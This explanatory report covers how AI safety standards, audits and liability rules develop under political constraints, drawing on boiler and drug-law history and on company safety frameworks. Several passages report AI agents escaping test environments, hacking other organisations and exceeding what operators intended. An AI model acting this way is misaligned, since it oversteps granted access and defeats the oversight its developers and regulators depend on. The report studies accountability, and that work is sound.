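# Building AI safety standards, audits and accountability rules step by step under political constraints

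## What AI standards, audits and liability rules are, and who makes them

AI accountability rules let people outside an AI company find out whether its systems are safe, and act when they are not. They include technical standards, audits by independent bodies, duties to publish safety information and report accidents, and laws on who pays for harm. Most are a few years old. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, and California, New York and Illinois have since enacted narrower laws on the most capable models. Much of the rest is voluntary, including company policies, testing agreements between developers and governments, and guidance.

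Standards, audits and liability rules work in sequence. Someone sets a rule, someone checks whether the developer follows it, someone outside the company learns the result, and someone imposes a consequence. Suppose a developer announces that its newest model cannot help an amateur make a biological weapon, but the company designed the tests, ran them and wrote up the results itself. Outsiders would have little basis for judging the claim.

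A technical standard is an agreed written specification of how to make, test or manage something. Here it might fix which tasks testers give the model and what score counts as dangerous. In an audit, outside examiners check whether the developer ran those tests properly and whether the model on sale is the one it tested. Under reporting duties, regulators and the public learn the result and later bad news, such as the theft of the model. Under liability rules, a court could make the developer pay if its claims about the model were false and people died.

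Liability also reaches back to the first link. Under the rule of negligence a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so a court has to decide what a careful developer would have done, and a published standard or a clean audit is evidence on that point. (Under strict liability the developer pays for the harm however careful it was.)

### The main terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, and a frontier developer is a company that trains one. "Most capable" is awkward to define in law. US state laws set the threshold at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations used in training. The EU uses a lower threshold and can also designate models below it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose counting a system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests.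 They argue that capability bears more directly on risk than computing power or spending does. The choice of definition matters for the biological claim because a developer that trains efficiently could build a model that answers virology questions as well as its rivals' models do and still stay under the computing threshold.

A safety framework is a document in which a developer publicly states which severe risks it tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. Claims like the one about amateurs and biological weapons usually come from such a document. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that all nine share only four duties: write a framework, publish it (often with parts blacked out), assess the model's risks and reduce them. All four duties let the developer choose its own thresholds and judge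 its own test results.

The US frontier laws define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident of a kind the law lists. Every list includes biological weapons, but none includes large-scale manipulation or violations of rights, both of which CSIS found that the European rules cover.

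Brundage and colleagues distinguish between "audit" and "evaluation", which companies often use interchangeably. Evaluation measures or characterises something, such as how well a model guides a novice through a laboratory procedure. Verification confirms whether a particular statement is true, such as the developer's statement that it ran that test on the final version of the model. A third-party audit, in which an outside body examines whether the developer's claims are true and whether its practices meet a stated standard, can involve both. In the audits Brundage and colleagues describe, the auditors also get deep access to non-public information.

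An audit gives outsiders assurance, meaning justified confidence in its conclusions. An auditor who only reads a company's summary of its biological tests can provide less assurance than one who reruns them, and the proposed AI Assurance Levels grade audits on roughly this basis.

### Who writes the standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish international standards, including joint standards on AI. Committees of national delegates draft them. CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC. None of the four can force companies to follow its standards, but a contract or law can give the standards legal force by referring to them. In the EU, a company that follows certain CEN and CENELEC standards is presumed to comply with the law.

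The United States has a government body for this work, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Its AI guidance is voluntary too. NIST also develops the measurements that standards depend on. In July 2026, it announced a platform that grades AI models in selected areas on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

### Government evaluators

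Three public bodies test frontier models or oversee their testing, and their legal powers differ enormously.

The American body, which is part of NIST, began as the US AI Safety Institute. It was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to SSTI, the Commerce Department told it at the 2025 renaming to develop guidelines, help industry write voluntary standards and sign voluntary agreements with developers. It now has testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but it cannot demand access to a model or block a release.

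Voluntary testing has still had some effect. Brundage and colleagues cite pre-release tests by CAISI and its British counterpart that found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. But CAISI is small, and outsiders now learn little from it. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. It had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House's voluntary framework for testing frontier models was still secret in September, a month after officials finalised it. If CAISI tested the biological claim today and found it false, the developer would find out, but the public might not.

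The US government has coercive powers over AI models, but it has kept them away from the people who test the models. In June 2026 it used export controls to bar non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. CAISI was only peripherally involved, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. The move might bring the testers closer to such decisions, but critics fear it will also make their findings easier to suppress. A bill to establish CAISI in law cleared a House committee in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

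The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has more money but no more legal power. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK Government gave two reasons for setting it up: developers' own safety research followed no common standard of quality, and only governments can run tests that touch national security, because those tests require very sensitive knowledge. The second reason fits the biological claim closely, since a thorough test requires knowledge of how people build biological weapons.

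AISI's findings do reach the public. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told Parliament in September 2026 that the length of cyber tasks which frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. He also reported incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had gone beyond what their operators intended, including one at AISI. But the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, concluded in July that AISI depends on companies' cooperation and has no connection to regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found that British law lacks, among other things, a statutory right of access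 to models, independent verification of safety claims, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has most of the powers the other two lack. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) sets them out by article of the AI Act. Article 91 lets the office demand documents, which for the biological claim would mean the developer's test records. If those are not enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model directly, appoint independent experts and request access, including to the source code. Article 93 lets it require the developer to reduce the risk or, at the extreme, withdraw the model from the European market. Article 101 backs these powers with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever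 is higher.

It is unclear how much the office will use its formal powers. The European Commission says its first choice is "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, and it keeps the formal powers for cases where those fail. The office is also short of staff. Christoph described the unit responsible for the riskiest models as small, and the supply of outside experts able to test them as even smaller.

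The first real test of the Act is under way. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments and hacked other organisations, and in October the Commission sent both companies requests for information. As of 6 December it was still assessing the replies, but formal investigations could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether the Commission has authority over an escape during internal testing.

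### Private evaluators, legislatures, courts and insurers

Private evaluators have only the powers that a developer grants them by contract. METR, a Californian non-profit, measures the length and difficulty of the tasks that AI systems can complete on their own. Apollo Research, in London, specialises in tests for deceptive behaviour. AVERI, where Brundage works, develops standards and methods for auditing. Brundage and colleagues report that the public rarely sees the terms on which developers give such groups access, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The Federation of American Scientists, in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), says that safety claims still rest entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. Both papers argue for more auditing, and several of Brundage's co-authors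 work for organisations that would gain business if audits became normal. But their description of present practice is hard to dispute, since in most places no law gives outside evaluators a right of access.

Legislatures can create that right and can attach penalties to any other link. Courts usually act after harm has occurred. They can order a company to hand over internal records and can award damages, but only once somebody sues, which for the biological claim could mean waiting for an attack. Insurers have no legal authority over developers, but they can charge them more or refuse to cover them. Brundage and colleagues say some insurers already exclude AI-related harm because they cannot estimate it, and argue that audits would supply the missing data.

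### Why each link needs the others

An audit needs a clear criterion, because without one two honest auditors could reach opposite verdicts. For example, an auditor checking that a model "cannot help an amateur make a biological weapon" must decide whether the amateur is a school leaver or a chemistry graduate, and whether "help" means any useful fact or only help beyond what a search engine gives. Brundage and colleagues say their own proposal presupposes meaningful standards to audit against and strong incentives to comply with them.

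A criterion needs a measurement. If a standard says that a model must not "substantially" raise a novice's chance of completing a dangerous task, testers could put written questions to the model, which is quick but measures knowledge more than practical help. Or they could give two groups of novices the same harmless laboratory task, let one group use the model, and compare results. This measures practical help more directly, but it is slow and relies on the harmless task being a good stand-in for the dangerous one. Neither method can prove that the model cannot give substantial help. A model that gave no useful help in the test might give some to a more persistent user or after an update, and an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks of a change in the system. A developer can therefore defend only the weaker claim that a stated test on a stated version found no substantial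 help.

A finding also needs a consequence. A developer that learns its model fails a test may fix it out of conscience or fear for its reputation, and the pre-release tests by CAISI and AISI suggest that some do. But the developer is also under pressure to ship, and a fix can delay its release while a rival that skipped the test faces no delay. This is the main reason voluntary checking tends to be weakest where it matters most, because the developers with the most to hide can decline it.

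### What "incremental" and "political constraint" mean

Rules grow incrementally when each step adds a modest duty to the existing rules. AI rules usually begin as company promises, then become a shared code, and then a law makes part of that code binding. Political scientists call this layering, because new rules are added to the old ones without replacing them. CSIS found that the most demanding American state proposals failed, while modest ones close to existing industry practice became law. A duty dropped from one bill can return in another, as when Illinois enacted the mandatory third-party checks that lawmakers in New York and California had removed from their bills before signature.

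A political constraint is anything that keeps lawmakers or officials from adopting, funding or enforcing a rule for reasons other than whether the rule would work. Examples include company lobbying, fear of losing ground to China, and the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws, which since December 2025 has included a task force to challenge them in court. A tiny budget constrains a testing office, just as a lack of legal powers does.

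Political constraints can loosen quickly, at least for a while. In 2023 OpenAI itself called for the government to license powerful models, but the idea soon lost political support. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House briefly considered requiring a government review before such models went on sale, but the order it issued in June made the review voluntary.

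## How safety institutions grew in other industries

Americans built the safety rules for steam boilers and for medicines one law at a time, over several decades. Both histories are long enough to test political scientists' theories of gradual change. Political scientists ask where a set of rules is likely to start and which parts will be hard to change later, and both questions matter to anyone now writing rules for AI.

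### Theories of gradual change

Lindblom (1959), in *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, imagined an official whose job is to set policy on inflation. Lindblom thought no one could list every value at stake, from full employment to the protection of small savings, and compare every possible policy, including the abolition of prices and markets. Real officials pick a simple goal, such as keeping prices level, ignore most other values, and compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one. They expect to be partly wrong and to come back to the problem. A small step that goes wrong does limited damage, and the next step can undo it. In a 1979 sequel, which Travelwest's *No. 94 Incrementalism (or muddling through)* summarises, Lindblom added that frequent small steps can change policy faster than rare large ones.

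If this is right, a regime starts close to what the industry already does, and no part of it becomes especially hard to change. But that holds only if officials learn of their mistakes and have the power to act on them.

The political scientist John Kingdon explained in the 1980s why governments often cannot act. A law changes when people are paying attention to a problem, a workable solution exists, and politicians have a motive to adopt it. These conditions develop separately and coincide only briefly, in what Kingdon called a window of opportunity. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that attention often moves on before anyone can design a solution from scratch, so someone must already have prepared one. Most windows close without being used. On Kingdon's account, a regime starts with whatever draft is available when attention arrives, even if its author wrote it for a different problem,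 and further change has to wait for another window.

*Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) gives reasons to expect early choices to stick. An urn that starts with one red ball and one black shows how this can happen. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The final mix could be almost anything, but the first few draws largely determine it. Institutions can behave in the same way because firms and officials train staff, build relationships and form lobbies around existing rules, which makes switching harder every year.

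Pierson argues that the effect is stronger in politics than in markets. No competitor drives a bad agency out of business, and legislators often deliberately make their laws hard to repeal. Changing course also causes politicians trouble now, while the benefits go to their successors. Ronald Reagan's budget director, David Stockman, declined to spend political capital on Social Security's long-term finances because they were "some other guy's problem". So the starting point is partly an accident, and the earliest choices are the hardest to reverse because even the steps Lindblom considered reversible become less so the longer they stand.

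Even entrenched rules change, and Mahoney and Thelen's *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* distinguishes four ways this happens. Which one is likely depends on whether defenders of the old rules can block change and how much discretion the rules leave to those who interpret and enforce them.

| Type of change | What happens | Can defenders block change? | Discretion in the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
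| Displacement | New rules replace the old ones | No | Little |
| Layering | New rules join the old ones | Yes | Little |
| Drift | The rules stay the same while the world changes around them | Yes | Much |
| Conversion | Officials or courts put the old rules to new uses | No | Much |

Where opponents are strong, a regime should start weak and keep its core as additions build up around it. A weak regime can also become strong. When Congress created the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in 1964, it gave the agency little power, more or less deliberately. The agency's officials worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, and judges read the law so broadly that the law became the basis of one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world.

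### Steam boilers

In May 1824 the steamboat Aetna exploded in New York harbor and killed 13 people. A bill in the House of Representatives to look into banning high-pressure boilers failed soon after it left committee. In 1830 the Helen McGregor blew up near Memphis and killed about 60, and a bill for federally funded inspections failed two years later. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes both failures and the government's one useful response. The Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to find out why boilers burst. Between 1831 and 1836 its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved the popular theory that boilers burst because the water inside broke down into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen exploded.

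By 1838 steamboat explosions had killed more than 2,000 Americans, according to *Exploding Steamboats, Senate Debates, and Technical Reports*. A Philadelphia panel had already recommended safety rules after an inquiry in 1817, as Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* recounts. The Senate passed a bill early in 1838, at President Van Buren's urging, but the House might well have let it die. Then on 25 April the Moselle exploded near Cincinnati. Langlois and colleagues put the toll at 151, while Invention & Technology estimates that only 117 of more than 300 passengers survived. The bill became law by July, 14 years after the steamboat Aetna exploded.

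The Act was the first federal safety regulation in the United States, and it was weak. It required inspectors to examine boilers twice a year but gave them no criteria for passing or failing one. Boat owners paid the inspectors five dollars per inspection, a fee set by Congress, and the inspectors had no other income from the work. Many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent. Even honest ones achieved little, because just looking at a boiler reveals almost nothing about the pressure it can withstand. The Act also treated an explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing.

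Congress took another 14 years to fix this. The usual explanation for the new law is a run of disasters. *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia entry, counts seven explosions and more than 700 deaths in the eight months before it passed. That number looks high, even for the whole country, because the rates given by Langlois and colleagues imply 388 explosion deaths on the western rivers in 1851 and 1852 combined. Lawmakers and engineers also had a much better idea by 1852 of what a good boiler law should contain. The Franklin Institute's findings had first appeared in a small edition that few rivermen saw, but in 1849 the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of a report with long extracts from them. Western boat owners wanted a new law too, so that the government would pay for inspections.

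The Steamboat Act of 1852 created a federal inspection service. Each year, inspectors had to test every boiler by filling it with water and pressurising it to one and a half times its working pressure. The working pressure could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch. Inspectors could order changes at any time, and they also licensed engineers and pilots. One safety valve had to be kept in a locked case, because crews were known to tamper with valves to get more speed.

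At the owners' urging, Congress also dropped the rule that treated an explosion as evidence of negligence. Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors* reported in 1853 that the new Act exempted ferries, tugs, towing boats and all steamers under 150 tons. The Act was layering in the strict sense, because Congress wrote it as an amendment to the 1838 Act and the old inspection system continued for many years on boats that carried no passengers.

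Langlois and colleagues tested whether the two Acts worked, using data on western river traffic from 1825 to 1860. They estimated how the rate of explosions per person-mile varied with time, the age of the fleet, crowding and whether each Act was in force. The 1838 Act had no detectable effect in any version of the model. Their main estimate implies that the 1852 Act reduced explosions by about 65 percent. Their projection of the earlier pattern gave 0.0095 explosions per million person-miles for 1853, but the actual rate was 0.0022. By 1860 the projection had fallen to 0.0037 and the actual rate was still about 0.0022.

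Steamboats were becoming safer anyway, and the 1852 Act brought the improvement forward. Its effect may be somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, because in the years just before it passed, many boats had adopted a pump that kept water flowing into the boiler while the boat stood at the dock, where most explosions happened. With only eight years of data after the Act, it is hard to separate its effect from the pump's. By contrast, the 1838 law, which set no criteria for inspections and had the people under inspection pay for them, made no measurable difference.

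Neither Act covered boilers on land. By the late nineteenth century steam drove factories across the country, and their boilers exploded too. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) counts thousands of explosions in the United States and Europe over the century, nearly all of which drew little attention elsewhere. In March 1905, 53 years after the second steamboat law, a boiler explosion destroyed the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. A manager at the insurer Hartford Steam Boiler blamed "a defect that was impossible to discover". If that was right, better inspections would not have saved the factory, and the remedy had to be rules on how to build boilers.

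Massachusetts passed a boiler law in 1907 despite manufacturers' complaints of "needless government interference", according to J. F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015), a contractor's account. A five-man Board of Boiler Rules wrote the technical requirements. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) has published conflicting accounts of who created the board. *140 Years and Counting* credits the state, while *The True Harnessing of Steam* credits ASME.

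Manufacturers sometimes proposed rules themselves. A report preserved by Maritime History of the Great Lakes shows that in January 1903, two years before the Brockton explosion, their trade association brought the steamboat inspectors a plan for rewriting the federal boiler law. Its spokesman was Edward Meier, who ran a boiler company. In 1911 Meier, by then president of ASME, proposed a national code, and a former member of the Massachusetts board chaired ASME's committee. Manufacturers plausibly wanted uniformity, since a company that sells boilers in many states would rather meet one specification than a different one in each. ASME published the 114-page code in 1915.

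The code had no legal force of its own. States adopted it one at a time, and some took decades to do so. In 1919 state inspectors founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors so that a boiler approved in one state would be accepted in others.

### Medicines

At the start of the twentieth century, an American company could put morphine in a syrup for teething babies without listing it on the label. Members of Congress had introduced about a hundred food and drug bills since 1879, and nearly all had failed. Harvey Wiley, the chief chemist at the Department of Agriculture, had campaigned for years for a general law. Journalism then made such a law politically possible. Magazines exposed quack remedies in 1905, and in February 1906 Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, a novel about the meatpacking industry that disgusted the public. Congress passed the Pure Food and Drug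 Act that June.

The Act banned the sale across state lines of adulterated or misbranded drugs and required labels to disclose certain ingredients, including alcohol, opium and cocaine. Companies could still sell untested medicines, and the government could act only after a medicine was on the market. The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in 1911, when it held that misbranding did not cover false claims that a medicine cured a disease. Congress banned such claims the next year, but only where the government could prove that the seller meant to defraud.

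In 1933 officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) drafted a replacement for the 1906 Food and Drugs Act. Senator Royal Copeland of New York steered versions of it through Congress for five years, against opposition from medicine makers and the newspapers that carried their advertisements. In the autumn of 1937 a Tennessee company, S. E. Massengill, began to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison related to antifreeze, and nobody had tested the mixture for toxicity. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children. Selling an untested poison as medicine was not in itself illegal. The FDA could seize the product only because Massengill had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it did not.

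Copeland's bill became law in June 1938, 32 years after the first Act and eight months after the deaths. It required companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it, which turned out to be the most important part of the law. The bill had been before Congress since 1933 without that requirement, and lawmakers added it because of the elixir.

Companies still did not have to show that their drugs worked, and a new drug could go on sale automatically if the FDA raised no objection within 60 days. Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee began holding hearings on the high price of medicines in 1959. In 1961 he introduced a bill that dealt mostly with prices and patents but would also have required proof of effectiveness. By June 1962 a Senate committee had removed much of the bill.

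In July 1962 *The Washington Post* reported how narrowly the United States had avoided the thalidomide disaster. Doctors in dozens of countries had given the sedative to pregnant women, and it had caused severe deformities in an estimated 10,000 or more babies. The FDA had never approved it for sale because Frances Kelsey, a medical reviewer there, found the manufacturer's evidence inadequate and kept returning the application before the deadline. Meanwhile, the company had given tablets to more than a thousand American doctors for trials, and the FDA traced 17 affected US births.

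Congress passed a strengthened version of Kefauver's bill in October 1962, 24 years after the previous law. It required "substantial evidence" that a drug works, abolished automatic approval and made researchers obtain consent from people in drug trials. Kefauver had meant the bill to address high drug prices, but it passed because of the thalidomide disaster, and without its price controls. Requiring proof of effectiveness would not have kept thalidomide off the US market, since the drug did work as a sedative. The safety review introduced in 1938 had kept it out.

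### How the theories fare

Kingdon's theory fits these cases well. The 1962 law is almost a textbook example of a prepared solution being applied to a problem its author did not have in mind, and the 1838 boiler bill had already passed the Senate when the Moselle exploded. A prepared draft helps a great deal, but it need not be complete. In 1938, lawmakers wrote the crucial clause after the policy window had opened, which they could do because the rest of the bill was ready and the elixir had made it plain what was missing.

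Lindblom was right that rules start small. The 1838 inspections and the 1906 labels both required little of their industries. His more hopeful claim, that officials notice an error and correct it at the next step, fits the evidence badly. Complaints about the 1838 Act began almost as soon as it passed, but its inspectors kept collecting their five-dollar fees for 14 years.

The record partly supports Pierson's argument that early choices are hard to reverse. Congress did reverse some, including the inspectors' fee and the presumption of negligence, and in both cases boat owners wanted the change. The law's scope was much harder to change. Federal boiler law began with ships and continued to cover only ships while boilers spread through factories, which is what Mahoney and Thelen call drift. Drug law has kept the basic procedure of 1938, in which a company compiles a file of evidence and the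 FDA reviews it. The 1962 law raised the standard of evidence but kept the procedure. The FDA was slow to apply the new standard to drugs already on sale and was still finishing in the 1980s.

Disasters often influence when a safety law passes, but many lead to no law at all. The explosions on the steamboats Aetna and Helen McGregor produced no regulation, and neither did most boiler explosions on land. Kuenker, in a dissertation on steamboat and railway accidents, found that Americans adapted to the dangers while growing more dependent on the machines. Events without a death toll can also prompt new rules. The 1906 Act followed a novel and a series of magazine exposés, and Congress rewrote the rules for financial auditors after Enron's bankruptcy. Histories that work backwards from successful laws support the popular view that disasters drive safety law, because they leave out the disasters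 that changed nothing.

### Accidents in AI and in older industries

AI may differ too much from these industries for their history to be a useful guide. Boilers exploded on the western rivers in every year from 1825 to 1860. Each explosion left a wreck that investigators could examine, and the country survived to amend its laws. A frontier AI model might cause no visible catastrophe for years and then cause one too large to recover from. Its role in a disaster might also be hard to prove. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, investigators might never learn that it had. The major American safety laws also came 14 to 55 years apart, while AI capabilities change within months.

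Legislatures sometimes act on near misses. The United States tightened its drug law after thalidomide, even though most of the harm happened abroad. Congress also legislated on nuclear liability in 1957, before any serious accident at a US commercial reactor. AI has now had small, public accidents, such as the escapes and hacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in the summer of 2026. A duty to report such incidents would reveal more of them. A law that requires evidence of safety before sale, as the 1938 Act did, can also stop a product before it hurts anyone.

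This reply is partly right, but the thalidomide case makes it look stronger than it is. Americans could see photographs of children harmed by the same pills in Europe, so nobody had to argue about what would have happened if the FDA had approved the drug. After an AI agent escapes from a test, its developer can say that it has fixed the fault and a worse outcome was never likely, and outsiders will struggle to show otherwise. Small accidents may also reveal little about the risk of large ones. A law that reduces minor hacking incidents might do nothing about biological weapons, and regulators could not use the method of Langlois and colleagues to find out, because it needs years of frequent accidents before and after the law.

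The older cases are therefore a reasonable guide to how AI rules will develop after moderate, visible failures. For the worst failures, the rules would have to be in force before the first accident, and lawmakers rarely manage that. *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change*, a forum essay on lobbying in Washington, describes policymakers who privately agree with a proposal but wait for a crisis before acting on it. If they treat AI the same way, what they have ready when the crisis comes will matter a great deal. In 1938, lawmakers had a nearly finished bill, an agency to enforce it and eight months to write the missing clause.

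## From company promises to codes of practice

Most lawmakers who write rules for frontier AI have started from documents that the companies wrote. In July 2023 seven developers, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Their promises included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) and reporting publicly on what their models could and could not do. The companies said they would keep these commitments until regulation covered the same issues. The commitments carried no penalties, and the White House assigned nobody to check whether companies kept them.

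METR proposed that developers decide in advance which safeguards each level of capability would require. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits METR with the idea. Anthropic published such a policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind before the next summit, in February 2025. CSIS counts 20 signatories. Ten months after the deadline, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted only 12 published frameworks.

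### If-then commitments

Most frameworks centre on a conditional promise that if a model reaches capability X, the developer will have safeguard Y in place. Such promises suit risks that do not exist yet, and they let a company decide how to respond before it has a finished model and a launch date to protect.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, sets a threshold for chemical and biological weapons. If a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage, Anthropic says it will maintain or improve a set of protections. Classifiers, separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, block dangerous material, and only trusted users get exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find ways around the classifiers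 and has security controls against theft of the model's weights.

This is more precise than claiming that a model "cannot help an amateur", since an auditor would at least know who the amateur is. But "significantly" still has to be measured, and Anthropic has struggled to do so. In a post explaining its February revision, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing those tests does not show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such trials finish. It had switched on the safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution. That was probably the right decision, but Anthropic acknowledged that its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

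OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability, and also during development for one with "Critical" capability. In September 2026 the company applied the "Critical" level for the first time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that its Astra model, given the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

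So the thresholds do sometimes trigger action, but the company still decides whether a model has crossed one and whether the safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can reject. Outsiders cannot be sure who does the assessing. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, and OpenAI replied that the team remained.

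### Have companies kept their promises?

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies on each one. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what the indicator described. The two researchers agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

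The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI came top with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple came last with 13. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which is also good advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. On protecting model weights the average was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9 percent, but that is arithmetically impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks.)

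These scores measure disclosure better than they measure conduct. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security practices private. Some signatories barely develop models and had few weights to protect. A high score also doesn't show that the promise changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the next eight averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices were closer to the commitments.

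Stelling and colleagues scored what the twelve safety frameworks promise against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. The criteria are strict for a young industry, and one of the paper's authors had helped design them, so the absolute scores should not carry much weight.

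A framework that combined the companies' best existing practice on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. Most companies therefore leave out commitments that at least one competitor has found workable.

The frameworks' wording also makes it hard to hold companies to them. Most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. None promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference. Promises this loose are hard to break, so a good record of keeping them would be weak evidence of safety.

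### How companies loosened their frameworks

A developer can also rewrite a promise before it becomes burdensome to keep. When OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as the news article *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported.

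Anthropic went further in February 2026, when the third version of its policy dropped a commitment to pause training. The original policy, quoted by PC Gamer, said that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own, but it promised to match them in some situations where it could be confident that its competitors were doing the same.

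Anthropic argues that risk depends on what all developers do. If careful developers pause while others carry on, it says, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research on the best models. In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company also cited competition and the lack of effective regulation. Under the revision, Anthropic must now publish a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months, and outside experts must review the report in certain circumstances. The company also sets public safety goals and grades its own progress on them, though it says the goals are not hard commitments.

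Critics had understood the pause as a real constraint. In the forum discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant conceded that Anthropic had given the impression that it had bound itself in advance. Another replied that Anthropic employees had told them this more than a dozen times. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such promises worthless.

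The old policy had some value, since it pushed Anthropic to build its biological safeguards. But the collective problem Anthropic describes, in which it pauses while less careful rivals press on, was foreseeable in 2023. By Anthropic's own account, that situation had not yet arisen when it withdrew its promise to pause, the most demanding promise in any framework.

Companies can also tighten their frameworks. In August 2026, after an unreleased OpenAI model reached external systems during an internal test, the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and began to rewrite its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The next month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation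 before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It presented a full safety case, like those used in aviation, as a goal. Whether it loosened or tightened its framework, OpenAI made the decision alone and could reverse it alone.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU began with a law, the AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in this class. The legal text is short and does not explain how to assess or reduce the risk, so a code of practice provides the detail.

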